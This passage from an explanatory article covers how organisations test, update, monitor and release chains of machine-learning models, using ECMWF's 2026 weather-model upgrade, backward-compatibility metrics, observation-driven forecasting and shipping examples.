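A team also can't use swapping to learn which dependence to test before a fault appears. To catch the false rain before releasing AIFS 1.0, ECMWF would first have needed a reason to suspect soil moisture. Inspecting the network might provide one, for example if a feature responded to wet soil and increasing that feature produced rain. Failing to find such a feature would not rule out the link, since MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for blocking. Once a team suspects the link, altering the input is a more direct test than inspecting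 the network.

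## Testing, updating and redesigning the whole chain

To catch faults in links that nobody suspects, an organisation needs routines that cover the whole stack. It can test updates together with the programs that depend on them, change how it counts errors, or train the whole chain as one network.

### How ECMWF released its 2026 upgrade

ECMWF switched to IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2 with the same run on 12 May 2026, so the older AIFS never started from the new analysis in daily service. Users had received test data for several months beforehand. From 30 April until the day after the release, ECMWF froze the online editors where users choose their products.

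Other developers could use the test data to train their programs as well as check them. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe a Google model that takes in both ECMWF's analysis and raw satellite images. They trained the version in daily use on data up to 30 June 2026, including the experimental 50r1 data from 20 January to 11 May. Those 16 weeks covered part of the Arctic winter, a period with little data in the prototype set that ECMWF used for AIFS v2. Most of their published scores are for a version trained only on data up to 2023, so those scores don't show how much the test data helped.

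Testing with sample data quickly reveals when a program can't read a new file format, but a change in what a variable means is easier to miss. Cycle 50r1 of the IFS included such a change. The IFS calculates convective rain separately from large-scale rain, which comes from broad weather systems. The new cycle ordinarily moves 40% of the rain and snow particles from the convective part of the model to the large-scale part.

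This matters for ecPoint because its decision trees first sort forecasts by the convective share of the rain. Suppose the old cycle forecast 10 mm of rain, 8 mm of it convective. The share was 0.8, which put the case in the top class, above 0.75. If the new cycle counts 40% of that convective rain as large-scale, the share falls to 4.8/10 = 0.48, and the old trees would place the same rain two classes lower. An automatic format check would miss the change, because the variable keeps its name and unit and 0.48 is a plausible value.

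ECMWF (2026) therefore rebuilt the trees as well as recalibrating them. They now have about 1,400 end points instead of 400, each needing about 2,000 past cases instead of 200. A new branch depends on how dry the air near the ground is, because the IFS tends to forecast too much rain in dry air and too little in nearly saturated air. ECMWF found this partly because a user had complained about excessive rain forecasts in 2025.

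The recalibration fixes only ECMWF's own downstream program. A private flood model that uses the convective share also needs recalibrating, and its owner has to read the announcement to find that out.

### Counting new errors

Average scores can hide a different problem, which is that a better model may fail on cases that the old one got right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend measuring this before every update. They use two ratios, both calculated on the same test cases:

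$$\text{BTC} = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}, \qquad \text{BEC} = \frac{\text{cases that both models get wrong}}{\text{cases that the new model gets wrong}}.$$

Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. Both are 100% if the update only removes errors.

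Suppose a program that warns of late ships has 100 test cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 |
| Old model wrong | 13 | 7 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But the new model gets right only 72 of the 80 cases the old model got right (a BTC of 90%), and only 7 of its 15 errors are ones the old model also made (a BEC of about 47%). Downstream programs have never had to handle the other 8 errors, which are more than half of the total.

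Some new errors appear even if a team changes only the random numbers used in training. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data. On average, the second model correctly predicted 94.5% of the cases the first had predicted correctly (BTC), and 78.3% of the second model's errors were ones the first had also made (BEC). A team should compare its update with a baseline of this kind, since 100% is rarely attainable.

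They also simulated a stack that detects forged receipts. One program reads the characters, and another looks for known fake company names, such as "G00gle" with zeros or "Nlke" with an L. Retraining the character reader on five times as much data, with some labels for similar characters swapped, raised its overall accuracy from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. BTC was 89% and BEC 71%, both below the baseline. From single-character results like these, the researchers estimated that the chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. They didn't test real receipts, but the example shows how an update that raises average accuracy can disable a rule that depends on a few characters.

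For arrival times, a shipping line would first have to decide what counts as correct, such as a prediction within three hours. Even then, the two ratios can miss the fault in the Hamburg example if they are calculated only for the Berth model. An update that removes that model's error in Hamburg and changes nothing else introduces no new errors, so its BTC and BEC are both 100%. But the combined model still adds 6 hours and now gets Hamburg wrong. The shipping line would catch this by also calculating the ratios for the final arrival times.

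### Training against new errors

A team can also discourage new errors during training. Srivastava and colleagues tested a method from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, which adds a penalty wherever the old model $h_1$ gave the correct answer $y$ for an input $x$. With $L$ for the new model's ordinary loss on that case, the new loss is

$$L_c = L + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,L.$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. If $\lambda$ is 1, an error counts double on cases the old model got right.

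Penalising new errors can lower accuracy. Suppose one candidate makes 15 errors, 8 of them new, and another makes 18 errors, 2 of them new. If each error counts as 1 and each new error adds a further $\lambda$, their losses are $15 + 8\lambda$ and $18 + 2\lambda$. The second candidate has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, so the team accepts three more errors overall to avoid six new ones.

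In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, however, the penalty improved both compatibility and accuracy. They had trained the old image classifier on clean data and the new one on a larger set in which some cars were labelled "truck" and some trucks "car". The old model usually disagreed with the false labels, so the penalty probably gave more weight to the correct ones. Accuracy on cars and trucks was still lower than when the new model was trained without false labels.

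The downstream model can also be trained to tolerate several versions of its input. ECMWF fine-tuned its six-week model, AIFS-SUBS, on a mixture of data so that it could start from either ERA5 or operational analyses. This should make it less dependent on the biases of one source, but the mixture can't include analyses from future upgrades, so a large one such as 50r1 might still cause problems.

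### Training the chain as one network

In a modular chain, each model is trained on its own score, so an upstream model can improve its score while making the final output worse. End-to-end training prevents this by adjusting every model to reduce the error in the final output. Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to a predictor and the optimiser that uses its predictions. Srivastava and colleagues still expect modular systems to remain in use, because people can understand them more easily, debug them faster and analyse their worst-case behaviour.

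ECMWF is testing the end-to-end approach with AI-DOP (artificial intelligence direct observation prediction). *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for trying it. First, ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, so a model that learns from ERA5 never receives most of the information. Second, it cites George Craig's estimate that better initial conditions could add four to five days of useful forecast, compared with one to two days from a better forecast model.

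AI-DOP learns to predict the observations of one period from those of the period before. An encoder turns the measurements into an internal state, a processor moves that state forward in time, and a decoder turns it into predicted measurements. Neither the training nor the forecast uses any analysis or reanalysis.

The first real-time version was running daily by April 2026. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the later prototype, which is a version of the AIFS trained on gridded observations. It works through the latest 30 hours of measurements in five windows of six hours each, and the forecast starts from the resulting state. Two models run in parallel, with grids of about 100 and 30 kilometres. They use:

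- microwave and infrared measurements of temperature and humidity from satellites
- satellite measurements of wind over the sea, and winds calculated from the movement of clouds
- navigation signals that bend as they pass through the atmosphere
- weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft

New observations become available to the models every ten minutes, so ECMWF could in principle issue a forecast every half hour.

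Aardvark Weather, a system developed by a team led by researchers in Cambridge, also forecasts from observations. It doesn't need an analysis in daily use, but its developers used ERA5 as a training target, so it can still inherit ERA5's errors. *Aardvark weather* (2024) compares the system with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, and with GFS, the American one. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compares GraphDOP, an earlier AI-DOP model, with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022. The GraphDOP results in the table are for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

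| Model and quantity | Result against the physics forecasts |
|---|---|
| GraphDOP, temperature at two metres | Better than the IFS until day 4 |
| GraphDOP, wind at ten metres | Better than the IFS until day 10 |
| GraphDOP, height of the 500 hPa surface | Similar for 24 to 36 hours, then worse |
| Aardvark, temperature at 850 hPa | Better than GFS throughout and than HRES from day 8 |
| Aardvark, humidity at 700 hPa | Better than GFS from day 2 and than HRES from day 5 |
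| Aardvark, height of the 500 hPa surface | Worse than both until day 8 |

Early in the forecast, GraphDOP is much more accurate than the IFS near the ground, with an error of 1.8 °C in two-metre temperature against 2.4 °C. But the comparison covers one summer month, which favours GraphDOP because its errors were higher in winter. Aardvark's gains at long lead times may partly come from smoothing, because its forecasts also become blurred.

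A newer study compared AIFS-DOP, the version of AIFS trained on observations, with the IFS over a full year in 2021 and 2022. Rivera (2026), in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*, reports that AIFS-DOP was competitive on several measures, particularly in the tropics, but notes that the study used the IFS of that time, not the current one.

### From the analysis to the sensors

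End-to-end training frees AI-DOP from some of the problems in earlier sections, but makes it more exposed to changes in the instruments.

| Event | AIFS, starting from an analysis | AI-DOP, starting from observations |
|---|---|---|
| New IFS cycle | May need retraining | Input stays the same |
| Bias in ERA5 | Can learn it | Has no contact with it |
| Bias in an instrument | The analysis removes part of it | The network must learn to correct it |
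| Instrument fails | A short IFS forecast helps fill the gap | The network must fill the gap |
| New instrument | Scientists add it to the analysis | The network needs past data from it |

The prototype has already received faulty data. Some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, and AI-DOP produced small areas of low pressure that didn't exist. According to Rivera, ECMWF removed these false lows by rejecting new measurements that differed too much from AI-DOP's previous forecast.

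Such a check can reject correct observations when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the previous forecast gives a pressure of 1,000 hPa at a buoy, and the program rejects any report that differs by more than 25 hPa. It would discard a false report of 950 hPa, but it would also discard a true one if the model had missed a violent storm. The analysis has a similar weakness, but it compares observations with a physics model, whereas in AI-DOP the network that makes the forecast also helps determine which data can correct it.

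Missing data do less harm if similar instruments remain. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) tested a system called ObsCast by withholding weather stations at random. Errors hardly changed when 30% of the stations were withheld and rose modestly when 50% were. This is a mild test because most of the missing stations still have working neighbours, whereas a failed satellite instrument removes one kind of measurement along the satellite's whole path.

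A more accurate model can also depend more on particular instruments. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) compares an analysis model trained on real satellite data with one trained on both real and simulated data. The second was more accurate, but it lost much more accuracy when navigation-signal data or data from either of two microwave instruments was withheld. The fine-tuned weather models had a similar weakness.

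New instruments pose the opposite problem. ESA's *A first* reports that the IFS began using cloud radar data from EarthCARE on 10 June 2026, about two years after the satellite's launch. An observation-trained network can't interpret a new radar's readings until it has been trained on them. Boucher and colleagues list both losing instruments and adding satellites among the problems they still have to solve.

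A network trained on observations may still need model data for places without instruments. Rasp and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3 on weather station observations and found strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas, where stations are rare. They added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random places, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. This greatly reduced the biases, but it made the network depend on a physics model again where observations were scarcest. WeatherNext 3 also still starts from ECMWF's analysis. ECMWF regards such hybrids as an alternative if AI-DOP falls short.

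### Checks without an analysis

People can compare an analysis with thermometer readings or swap it for another analysis, as ECMWF did to trace the worse AI forecasts to Cycle 50r1. AI-DOP has no part they can swap like this. GraphDOP's internal state has 1,024 numbers at each grid point, and a newly trained version may use them differently, so engineers can't simply combine the encoder of one version with the processor of another.

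They can recover part of this check by having the decoder produce a full weather map. ECMWF used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. The reconstruction's large-scale patterns resembled ERA5's, but its air was too humid in dry regions and its hurricanes were too weak. ECMWF says that ERA5 and its successor will remain the trusted basis for training AI models.

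Engineers can also check the maps against physical laws. Lean, Alexe and colleagues, in *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, use the balance between wind and pressure. With $u$ and $v$ for the eastward and northward wind and $\Phi$ for the height of a pressure surface times gravity, they calculate

$$f = \frac{v\,\dfrac{\partial\Phi}{\partial x} - u\,\dfrac{\partial\Phi}{\partial y}}{u^2+v^2}.$$

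One test checks whether a forecast's winds are consistent with its pressure field. It multiplies the slope of a pressure surface by gravitational acceleration, then divides by the speed of the wind blowing at right angles to the slope. In balanced flow, the result should equal the Coriolis parameter, which depends only on latitude and the Earth's rotation and is about 0.000103 per second at 45° north. If a pressure surface there rises by 21 metres over 100 kilometres towards the east, a northward wind of 20 metres per second gives the right value, and a wind of 15 metres per second gives a value a third too high. The test needs no observations, but it would not detect that a well-balanced storm was in the wrong place.

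End-to-end training also helps with diagnosis, because gradients run from the forecast back to the measurements. Boucher and colleagues used these gradients to find which satellite readings mattered most for predicting a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, up to three days before it arrived.

It is hard to tell whether an uncertain forecast is due to poor observations or a poor model. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) estimates the uncertainty from each source separately by varying the encoder and the forecasting part independently. To test the separation, the researchers withhold one type of observation. The observation uncertainty should then rise while the model uncertainty stays the same. If both rise, the method has failed to separate them.

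### Monitoring, fallbacks and staged release

After a release, someone has to monitor what passes between the models as well as the final score. *Behind every forecast* (Snell, 2026) describes how ECMWF already monitors the first link in the chain by checking incoming observations for anomalies. A shipping line could check the forecasts it buys in the same way.

Averages make poor alarms because they hide faults at a few points, as with the false rain. Suppose a link carries 10,000 values a day, and 20 of them shift by five standard deviations. Checking every point for departures of more than three standard deviations would catch nearly all 20, but also raise about 27 false alarms a day. Requiring two such days in a row at the same point would cut false alarms to about one every two weeks, if the days are independent.

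An alarm shows that an input has changed. The change may be an improvement, so the next step is to test the downstream programs. Separate checks on each variable can also miss a change in how variables combine, such as wet soil under dry air. At the shrinking container carrier, such checks would have suggested that all was well, because its ships became fuller as its forecasts got worse.

When a fault appears, reverting one program may not be enough. A company that found a problem on 13 May 2026 could reinstall its old software, but ECMWF's live data came from the new cycle. A fallback therefore needs its own source of suitable input. It also shouldn't share the main system's weak points. AI-DOP and the IFS use different methods but receive their observations through the same ECMWF processing system.

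Suppose a main system and its backup each fail on 2% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 2,500. If half of each system's failures come from a shared data feed, both fail on about one day in 100.

Releasing a chain in stages limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. *A Start To End Machine Learning Approach To Maximize Scientific Throughput* (Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a plan for a chain of models at SLAC, an American laboratory with an X-ray laser. Engineers first test each model alone, with an operator who can veto its recommendations. They then connect the models, measure how errors grow along the chain, and finally optimise the whole chain. The share of vetoed recommendations serves as a measure of trust, but it also falls if operators stop checking carefully, so a team should compare it with actual results.

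In logistics, Hapag-Lloyd sets an error limit that new versions of its arrival models must meet before release. This check works best if the company accepts or rejects all four models as a set, so that the combined model always runs with the base models it was trained on. A check can also apply to single outputs. Rasp and colleagues withheld WeatherNext 3's forecasts of one type of solar radiation because those forecasts were much worse than expected, and released the rest.

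A shipping line might next give a new program to a tenth of its ships, chosen at random, and compare their fuel use and delays with those of the others. But such a trial can miss crowding. In the earlier example with two ports, only 5 ships would be left waiting during the trial, compared with 50 after a full release. To detect the crowding before a full release, the line would have to switch every ship bound for one pair of ports to the new program and compare the queues there with those at similar ports.
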